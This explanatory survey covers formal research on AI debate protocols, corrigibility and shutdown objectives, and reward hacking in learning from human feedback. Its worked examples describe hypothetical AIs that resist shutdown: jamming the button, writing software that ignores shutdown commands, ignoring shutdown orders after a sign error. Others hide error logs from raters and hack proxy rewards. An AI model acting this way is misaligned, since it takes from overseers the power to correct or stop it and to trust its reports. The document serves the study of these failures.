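In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong.

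Suppose Alice is honest and defends a true claim. Bob has rated it 50% likely.

1. Alice says that 50% is too low. She offers three subclaims, and the main claim counts as true if at least two of them are.
2. Bob rates each subclaim.
3. The protocol works out what these ratings imply for the main claim. Alice gains if the implied rating is above 50% and loses if it is below, in proportion to the difference.
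4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's rating of it is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats with a larger stake. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true.

The table shows Alice's average gains when all three subclaims are true. The first round is worth 1 point, and the judge settles one subclaim in a second round worth 80 points. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

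| Bob's rating of each subclaim | Implied rating of the main claim | Alice's gain in round 1 | Alice's gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.47 | 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 40 |
| 10% | 2.8% | −0.47 | 72 |

Bob can avoid an early loss by staying consistent with his first rating, but he then loses much more when the judge answers. He loses least by rating the subclaims correctly at once, and he would have lost nothing in these rounds if he had rated the main claim correctly too. The completeness proof uses this idea to show that an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does.

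The proof requires Alice's argument to be stable: small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error about the main claim. In the example, taking ten percentage points off each rating lowers the implied rating by less than three points. But if the main claim depended on ten subclaims all being true, and Bob rated each at 90%, the implied rating would be only 35%. He could then be badly wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about any subclaim, and Alice could gain little by challenging him.

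The soundness proof covers the case where Alice is dishonest. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob rates the first at 90%. His later ratings can depend on the earlier subclaims, so he can also express his belief that not all ten are true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 times the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake otherwise, so her average gain is zero. Alice also receives a separate reward when her original answer agrees with Bob's first rating, so she does better on average by answering truthfully.

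For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some Bob can produce ratings that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using not too much more computing power than she has. How much more depends on the number of subclaims, because one factor in the bound quadruples with each additional subclaim and passes a million at ten. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the correct answers at every stage. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but does not show whether training would find one.

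### Barnes's objection and the hidden assumptions

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized the protocol for other alignment researchers, and Barnes replied. She praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. The difficulty then was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and she had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring both. The new protocol protects the judge from fragile dishonest arguments but gives no guarantee for honest arguments that are equally fragile.

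Irving agreed with her initial comment, and the summary states that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, replied that the result should still matter to people who had expected dishonest arguments to win. Both points seem right, since the protocol makes debate safer in theory but may be unable to confirm many true answers. Barnes gives the example of an AI that learns to translate without any translated examples and may have no compact, stable argument for its translations. She also acknowledges that her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

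Brown-Cohen and colleagues use independent evidence to make fragile arguments stable. If many independent pieces of evidence support each step, a majority vote among them can still be right when a few are wrong. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, and ten studies that share a faulty dataset could all be wrong. Stability is needed only for usefulness, but achieving it this way makes safety depend on the assumption of independence.

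Another assumption came out when a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol is meant for debaters with similar knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that a much stronger Alice could defeat Bob. The paper's mathematics includes this assumption by building Bob from the same set of functions available to Alice. Irving admitted that the authors had not stated it explicitly because they had taken it for granted for years. The 2018 paper had stated a similar requirement in plain English.

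Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to doubt negative-sounding claims. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could steer the debate toward questions the judge will get wrong. Bob's ratings may become inconsistent if he predicts the judge's mistakes, but if he gives the true probabilities, he loses when the judge answers. Irving called this "a big issue" and had no general solution. He pointed out that many organizations plan to use scalable oversight to supervise AI systems doing safety research, where people are inclined to be optimistic about new schemes. Any safety case built on debate would have to address such a bias.

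In both exchanges, informal review revealed something the proof did not state. But the formal version helped Irving answer the first question, because he could point to the definition that contained the assumption.

### New results in 2026

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) removed the assumption that debaters need similar knowledge to catch each other's lies. In one of their examples, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support it. If her claim about most papers is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one, even if he knows nothing about the papers.

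If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance falls to one in 50. The new rules let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. The protocol measures this sensitivity as roughly the inverse of Bob's chance, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

Alice has to defend whichever subclaim Bob picks by breaking it down in the same way, until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge directly. With three levels and a sensitivity of at most 4 at each, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. About 290 debates would catch it 99% of the time, whereas a complete check could involve 99³, or 970,299, final subclaims. One honest strategy for Bob works against every Alice and on every question. The 2025 proof covered only the average over many questions and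 allowed Bob's strategy to depend on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved a limit on any checker that can learn about human judgements only by asking for them. To judge an argument reliably, such a checker needs roughly as many questions as their own protocol does. If every step in the argument is essential, that is about as many as checking everything. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano had written that they could see no way to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The theorem shows that, in this model, no change to the rules would let a checker judge such arguments with few questions. Formal work thus established something that years of discussion had only made plausible. The theorem does not rule out a better protocol that exploits limits on Alice's computing power.

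*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes Bob and has a single AI prove its answers to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one of its main results requires that a small fraction of wrong human answers cannot change the conclusion. This condition is a special case of low sensitivity. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a judge has to read. If Alice writes out a computation of about a billion steps, the judge needs to read only 33 bits, 30 of which are Bob's pointer to the disputed step. But this analysis again gives both debaters unlimited power.

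The assumption about judges has been harder to remove. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the human's answer to the last subclaim counts as the truth, so a predictable bias in the human's judgment would still let Alice win with a false answer.

Experiments with AI debaters have not settled how common obfuscated arguments are. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 as some evidence that debate helps certain weaker AI judges check stronger models. They also mention a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning, trained with one model that criticizes proofs and another that criticizes the criticism. In his 2025 discussion with Barnes, Irving said experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended testing whether well-trained human judges who study each debate closely reach the right answer with very high reliability. A small average improvement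 over judging without debate would not establish that reliability, because a dishonest AI could exploit just the cases in which the judge fails.

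## Mathematical definitions of corrigibility and shutdown

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Since 2010 researchers have tried to write objectives that remove this incentive. Most of these objectives are short formulas applied to toy situations, so anyone can test one by working out what an AI would do to maximize it.

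### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person holding it, so Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to the explosion.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined a version of this idea in a three-step model. The AI acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, based on its ordinary goals, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Soares and colleagues wanted to add shutdown to these goals while meeting five requirements.

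| Requirement | Does utility indifference meet it? |
|---|---|
| The AI shuts down when someone presses the button | Yes |
| It has no incentive to prevent the press | No |
| It has no incentive to cause the press | No |
| It builds other machines and programs only if they also obey shutdown commands | No |
| Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goals | Yes, but in an undesirable way |

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose the AI's work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 2, the AI expects 6 when it leaves the button alone, so it would disable the button even if doing so lowered its reward by 1, because it would still be sure of 9. If shutdown is worth 20, the AI would prefer to be shut down, and might do something alarming to make the programmers press the button.

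Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with an adjustable one. After a press, the AI receives whatever it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that such an AI does shut down, and that it will not pay anything simply to change the chance of a press. They also derived how it values its first action:

value of an action = its expected ordinary utility, *given that the button stays unpressed*

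The condition at the end causes the failures in the table. In one example, the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. The AI could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10, and the AI builds it. An AI that cannot reach its button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad news so that the programmers press the button.

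The failure with other machines follows from the same formula. Suppose the AI is writing software to control construction machinery. The project is worth 99 if the software obeys shutdown commands and 100 if it doesn't, because obedient software takes slightly longer to write. The programmers assign a score of −1,000 to a shutdown that leaves the machinery running, but after a press, the adjustment adds 1,100 to that score, raising it to 100. The AI therefore writes software that ignores shutdown commands, and would do so however low the programmers set the score.

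Soares and colleagues found these problems by proving what an objective they had written implied. "Make the AI indifferent to the button" sounds reasonable, and it's hard to see how a reader would predict the mechanical arm from it. But this is not a clear case of formal work finding flaws in a design people had accepted. Armstrong's idea was about five years old, and the paper's objective was a variation on it. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machinery but still makes an AI take bad gambles.

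Writing the requirements down also raised questions that no theorem could answer. Requiring an AI to keep its machines obedient but "otherwise" pursue its goals doesn't specify how much time and effort it should devote to keeping them obedient. It is also unclear what "shut down" means for an AI halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby.

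Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes making shutdown an AI's goal, which drops the requirement that an AI should not want to cause its own shutdown. If such an AI gained access to its off-button, it would shut itself down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

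### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to make an AI's deference follow from its uncertainty. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +6 or −4 to the human, with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 1 on average. If the robot waits, a human who always decides correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields 3 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

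Real people make mistakes. If the human decides correctly with probability *p*, waiting yields

½ × 6*p* − ½ × 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

This is more than 1 only if *p* is above 0.6. The human has to be more reliable if the robot is already fairly sure the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Accuracy the human needs |
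|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.4 | 93% |
| 99% | 5.9 | 5.94 | 99.3% |

A robot that is completely certain about what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the same calculation applies when the robot is certain and wrong, which is when people most need the off switch.

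Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that makes it less useful. The paper also mentions that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

The original analysis of human error assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell-shaped curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

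### A sign error in the reward

A year before the off-switch game appeared, Soares and colleagues had argued in prose that uncertainty would not be enough. They imagined an AI whose designers told it to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would study people to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because the mistake is in the instruction, which the AI is certain about.

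Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, expressed this kind of objection as a game with numerical payoffs. In CIRL, the broader theory behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what a human wants by observing them. The AI in Carey's game can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which leads the AI to believe the risky action is worth 2 or +54.

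An AI with the sign error always takes the risky action, because even the lower value, 2, is more than 1. In 5% of cases the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so their average payoff is negative whatever instructions they give. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on and nothing from stopping, so it ignores the order to shut down.

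The off-switch game theorem is correct, but it assumes that the AI reasons correctly about what the human wants. Carey points out that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including that reasoning.

Carey also tested a cruder design, in which a separate piece of code forces the AI to stop when the human orders it to. The human can request the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. The advantage disappears if the AI can avoid situations where the shutdown button works. One form of utility indifference prevents this when avoiding the button would leave the AI slightly worse off, but not when it would leave the AI slightly better off, for instance because the AI can reuse the button's parts.

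Informal review found the central weakness before the theorem existed. Carey's game showed which assumption caused it. The game also allowed a direct comparison, in which one small piece of reliable code did better than an AI that had to decide whether to obey.

### When the human and the AI know different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human who shares the AI's goals.

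In the main example, an AI has some code that will delete files on a user's computer. The user knows which version of the operating system is running. The AI knows only whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

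If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which yields an average payoff of 1. The pair do best if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The AI then bypasses the user half the time, although neither of them has made a mistake.

Garber and colleagues show that an AI can ask for permission less often when the user knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks when the user can see only the first digit. When the user can see the whole number, the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking. The user can infer from a request which type of code the AI has, and a better-informed user can make more use of that information. In other games, letting the AI send one extra message changes the best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

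These results seem hard to reach by discussion, because the natural guess is wrong and only a worked example shows it. It is unclear whether the AI's behaviour is bad, though, since it bypasses the user to give the user a higher average payoff. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff formula may leave out things people care about, but they do not know how often such situations arise in practice.

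### A definition of power that rewarded ruin

*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) introduced a series of essays arguing that developers should train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other goal, an approach called "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the 2015 paper, but wrote the series independently. One essay, from June 2024, proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility based on how much power the AI gives the person in charge.

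Harms wanted power to mean that a person's choices shape the world. He imagined a queen whose servants read her body language and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders. She gets what she wants, but her orders have no effect, so her power should be zero.

In simplified form, his definition of power is the average, over randomly chosen values *v* and *v*′, of

*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))

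Here *f* is the AI's policy. It takes the person's true values, then the values the person's action expresses, and gives the outcome the AI brings about. The formula scores both outcomes by the values *v*. The person's action expresses *v* in the first term and *v*′ in the second, which is the baseline. The person's true values are *v*′ in both terms, so servants who ignore orders and read body language make the terms equal and score zero, as Harms intended.

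In November 2025, 17 months later, Harms reported that an AI maximizing this quantity would ruin the world.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are two equally common types of people. Each type's favourite outcome scores 1 for that type and 0 for the other, and a ruined world scores −10 for both. An obedient AI always provides the outcome a person requests through their action. A second AI checks whether the action matches the person's true values, then obeys if it doesn't and ruins the world if it does.

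| | Obedient AI | AI that ruins the world when actions match values |
|---|---|---|
| *v* and *v*′ are the same type | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| *v* and *v*′ are different types | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Ruin doesn't lower the second AI's score when the types are the same, because it appears in both terms and cancels out. When the types differ, ruin lowers only the baseline, which raises the score. A worse ruin would raise it further. If ruin were worth −100, the average would be 50.5. The formula rewards obedience only when people act against their own values. In reality people's actions usually match their values, so this AI would almost always choose ruin.

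Harms had considered whether the minus sign was dangerous, and reasoned that the AI could not work against *v* in the baseline because neither input there reveals what *v* is. But the AI doesn't need to know *v* to choose an outcome that nearly everyone would hate.

Removing the baseline fixes the problem in this example, since obedience then scores 1 and the ruin policy scores −4.5. Harms worried that the shorter formula would encourage an AI to accumulate power whenever its instructions were unclear. He kept the original only as a warning and wrote that the main lesson was not to trust his mathematics.

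### How the flaw stayed hidden

Several people commented on drafts of the series, including Nate Soares, first author on the 2015 paper. As far as Harms knew, none of the researchers who read the work noticed the flaw, but few of them had checked the mathematics closely and no colleague at MIRI had examined it seriously. Harms found the flaw himself while working through a toy problem that a reader had asked about.

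Readers did find other faults. One pointed out that a term meant to stop the AI from changing people's values would also stop it from protecting them against manipulation by others, and Harms agreed. Another asked whether the AI might force people to order whatever was easiest to provide. Harms calculated that this would give them zero power, and the reader replied that the single-step version, which contained the flaw, now looked fine.

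Harms had come close to identifying this failure in the original essay. He noted that an AI might raise its score by making some outcomes bad, but wrote that he wasn't sure how worried to be.

His own worked example could not have revealed the problem because it contained no outcome that most people would consider bad. It concerned the queen's diet, with three foods that she was equally likely to like or dislike. The two-type example above also misses the problem if it leaves out ruin. The AI then has only 16 possible policies, and obedience scores highest. With ruin included, there are 81 policies, and the one that causes ruin scores highest. A short program could check all 81 in an instant, but it would find the failure only if its author had included an outcome that everyone hates. Similarly, the BAN analysis of Needham-Schroeder found no attack because it left out dishonest participants.

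The case supports formal specification in one respect. Once Harms had written a formula, a single counterexample and a few lines of arithmetic were enough to show that it failed, and he could not argue that readers had misunderstood him. Nobody could have refuted the informal version, "give people more power over their world", in this way.

The formula may also have made the proposal seem more credible than it should have. Harms claimed in the overview that his measure gave a better solution to the shutdown-button problem than any other he had seen. Readers who skipped the mathematics may have assumed that someone else had checked it. But he also called the measure "assuredly wrong" from the start and advised against using it for training, so it probably misled few people into thinking it was ready to use.

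The evidence seems to favour the first reading, but a formula helps only if someone tries to break it. Researchers were slow to try here, although the test required no special software. By contrast, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, which measures how far a person can change an AI's behaviour, included a counterexample to its own measure. An AI could score highly by killing the person just before changing its behaviour as that person had asked.

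### Whether the informal idea survives

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target for anyone determined to build a very powerful AI, although he would prefer that nobody build one yet. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he argues that other approaches fail because they combine corrigibility with goals such as making the world good, which give the AI reasons to resist shutdown. His training proposal relies on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, so it does not need the formula. One reviewer of the series on LessWrong paid little attention to the formula for much the same reason.

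Harms also withdrew two claims about the plan that were unrelated to the formula. He had compared corrigibility to a basin, in which a nearly corrigible AI would roll toward the bottom with some help from its developers. He now thinks this picture hides how large a change each improvement might require. He also expects developers to run out of visible faults to correct long before an AI is reliably corrigible. Conversations with other researchers, chiefly Jeremy Gillen, persuaded him on both points, whereas a calculation changed his view of the formula.

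The idea behind Harms's formula could still be sound, but the formula's failure is some evidence against his claim that corrigibility is a simple concept. He had thought about the concept for a long time and still wrote a definition that rewards incorrigibility.

### Theorems about shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley presents the problem as a puzzle for decision theorists. He proves three theorems, which suggest that an agent satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, even when it must give something up to do so. One condition is that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an AI is indifferent between shutting down now and making 10 more widgets. It must then prefer making 11 widgets to shutting down, so a slight improvement in its prospects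 gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

The theorems are useful because they list the conditions that a designer could give up. Thornley proposes giving up the complete ranking, so that the AI would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time.

Suppose an AI scores 2 if someone shuts it down early and 10 if nobody does, with a 50% chance of each. Jamming the shutdown button would lower either score by 1 but cut the chance of an early shutdown to 1%. An ordinary AI compares its average score, which is 6 without jamming and 8.92 with it, and jams the button. Thornley's AI compares scores only between runs of the same length. It leaves the button alone because jamming would give it 1 instead of 2 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one.

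This reasoning assumes that jamming the button leaves the AI with fewer resources. Thornley argues that resistance will always use some up, but Carey's AI, which gains resources by reusing the button's parts, would be an exception. John Wentworth and David Lorell criticized the incomplete preferences themselves, arguing in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences could gain by committing in advance to fill them, which would bring back the original problem. Sami Petersen replied with a formal proof that an agent can keep such gaps and still avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. The proof does not establish whether training would produce such an agent. Harms objects to treating shutdown separately from the rest of corrigibility, which he compares to growing an animal's organs one at a time and stitching them together.

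Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with a theorem that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind. These environments let an AI tamper with its own reward, and they contain disasters that the reward mistakenly counts as good. Nayebi therefore gives the AI five separate objectives in order of priority:

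1. wait for the human's decision;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid large or irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The weights ensure that no gain on the task can justify failing to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the AI always waits, even when it and the human know different things. In the file-deletion example, the AI would accept an average of 1 instead of 1.75.

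The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the objective with the highest priority directly rewards waiting and penalizes everything else. In that game, an order to stop takes effect automatically once the AI has waited, so the proof does not have to rule out an AI that waits and then disobeys. A longer version covers many rounds and AIs that create copies of themselves. It allows for small errors in how the AI has learned its objectives, and the chance of a violation grows with those errors. Nayebi accepts that the hard part is then learning the objectives accurately, which includes preventing reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers intended).

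Two of Nayebi's other results limit what any such proof can guarantee. A corrigible AI can still do more harm than good on average, for example if the human fails to stop harmful actions. No program can decide, for every AI that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. Protocol analysts face the same limit but have still found many attacks.

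In 2015 Soares and colleagues objected to designs that add penalties for deception to an AI's other goals. If deceiving people would help the AI, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that fall outside the definition of deception. Nayebi ranks truthfulness above the task, but this does not remove the incentive. His definition requires every sentence the AI utters to be true, and carefully chosen true sentences can still mislead people.

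## Formal models of learning from human feedback

Debate and the corrigibility formulas are mostly proposals, but developers already train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

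Researchers have proved theorems about three ways learning from human feedback can fail. In each case, someone had already described or observed the basic failure.

| Failure | Earlier description or observation | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| An AI raises its proxy reward while doing worse at the real task | 1975 in economics, 2016 in a video game | 2022 |
| An AI makes its work look better to a rater who sees only part of it | 2017, with a simulated robot hand | 2024 |
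| An AI trained too hard on a reward model gets worse at the real task | By 2023, in experiments with RLHF | 2024 |

The formal work mostly gave these failures an exact form, but it also turned up two variants that the earlier observations had not shown.

### When a proxy reward is safe to maximize

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described how a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. In 2016 OpenAI researchers reported that an AI playing a boat-racing game circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when an AI could never exploit its reward in this way. It defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

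One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom looks safer because, whichever rooms the robot chooses, a plan that earns more reward is never worse for the owner.

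That changes if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic gives a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot instead cleans the whole house 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing, its average reward is 0.8, but its work is worth 1.2 on average. Switching from this random behavior to cleaning only the attic would raise the reward but leave the owner worse off.

The gamble works because cleaning the attic earns half of the highest possible reward but provides only a third of the highest possible value. Whenever a plan's position between the worst and best plans differs on the two scales, some gamble between those two plans falls between the two positions, so the two rewards rank the gamble and the plan differently. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for AIs that can commit to such a gamble at the start, and a more technical one for AIs that randomize at each step.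 If every random policy is possible, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does and those that score everything the same, which are useless. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help. Other unhackable proxies do exist if the AI has a fixed, finite list of policies.

Probably no one would have guessed so general a result from the boat race. But the theorem counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however small or unlikely to matter, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". They also note that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. In experiments from 2022 that they cite, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained AIs on deliberately flawed proxies, and reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. A developer could not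 have used the theorem to predict which five, because it classes almost every proxy as hackable.

In 2024, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, under which a proxy counts as hackable only if an AI that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than some reference AI, such as the one the developers started with. They apply this test only to proxies that track the true reward reasonably well for the reference AI. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this standard and proves, under its assumptions, that its repaired rewards meet it. The weaker standard is more useful to developers because a training method can satisfy it.

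### Raters who see only part of the work

In 2017 OpenAI researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of such cases. In the model, the AI sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. The rater judges the work by its expected value under that belief, so training favours whatever looks best to the rater.

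They define two failures by comparison with an AI that does the task as well as possible:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the AI causes the rater to overestimate its work by more, and so appears to do better.
- **Overjustification:** the AI causes the rater to underestimate its work by less, but does worse work as a result.

In the main example, an AI can install a piece of software, and the rater reads only the log. The AI can install it normally, install it with error messages switched off, or skip the installation. A successful installation always appears in the log. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the AI skipped the installation or hid a failure.

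Suppose a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. The table gives the true average value of each action, followed by its average value as the rater sees it. In the first case, the installation works 50% of the time, and a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second case, the installation works 10% of the time, and a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure.

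| Action | Case 1: real value | Case 1: as rated | Case 2: real value | Case 2: as rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | **0.5** | 0.5 | −3.9 | **−3.9** |
| Install with errors hidden | 0 | **1.5** | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Skip | 0 | −3 | **0** | −5.4 |

In the first case, the AI learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the AI should skip an installation that will almost certainly fail, but a suspicious rater would take the empty log for a cover-up, so the AI tries anyway and fails where the rater can see it. This is called overjustification. Making raters more suspicious can replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

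Lang and colleagues prove that if partial information leads training to choose the wrong behaviour, at least one of the two failures must occur. They assume that the same events always produce the same log. The proof is close to bookkeeping:

apparent value − real value = average overestimate − average underestimate

An AI that looks better than the best one but does worse has a larger gap between its apparent and actual performance, so it must have larger overestimates (deceptive inflation) or smaller underestimates (overjustification). Choosing these definitions was most of the work. The robot hand had already shown deceptive inflation seven years earlier, but overjustification is much less obvious, and someone who thought only about deception would probably have missed it.

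Lang and colleagues also studied whether developers could correct for what the rater can't see. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the AI switched off error messages, so feedback can't reveal how much the rater would mind the difference, even if the developers know exactly what the rater believes. Training that took the rater's limited view into account found the best action in three of four small simulations, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

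The model can't represent an AI that tells the rater something false, a danger that matters for chatbots, because what the rater sees depends only on what happened. Lang and colleagues cite two other 2024 papers, by Carson Denison and colleagues and by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which report similar deception in trained language models when evaluators had limited information or time.

### A penalty for drifting from the original model

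A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Developers therefore often penalize the AI for drifting from the model they started with, so that it maximizes

reward − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of drift is KL divergence. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *q*(*x*) and the trained one gives it with probability *p*(*x*), the drift is the sum of *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) over all answers.

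Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) found that if an AI drifts too far from the original model while maximizing a flawed reward, its real performance starts to fall. This suggests keeping the AI close to the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this may not be enough, depending on how often the reward model makes enormous errors.

Suppose an AI occasionally gives a worthless answer that the reward model wildly overrates, just often enough to raise its average reward by about 10. The table shows how far the AI must drift from the original model to do this, under two assumptions about how often the original model already gives answers scoring above *t*.

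| Score of the overrated answer (*t*) | How often the trained AI gives it | Drift if the original probability is 1/*t*² | Drift if the original probability is e^−*t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the third column, the errors are heavy-tailed. Extreme errors are rare, but common enough that the AI can get the same extra reward with almost no drift by aiming at ever larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that an AI can then reach any reward with arbitrarily little drift while being no more useful than the original model. In the last column, the errors are light-tailed, and the AI cannot get the same extra reward with almost no drift. If the errors are also unrelated to how useful an answer is, weakening the penalty makes the AI more and more useful in Kwa and colleagues' model.

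Unlike the failure Gao and colleagues observed, this one can occur with very little drift. Laidlaw and colleagues had shown that penalizing drift in an AI's individual actions can be ineffective, and suggested penalizing drift in the situations it reaches instead. Kwa and colleagues point out that the theorem also affects this repair, because KL divergence has the same weakness when used to measure drift in situations.

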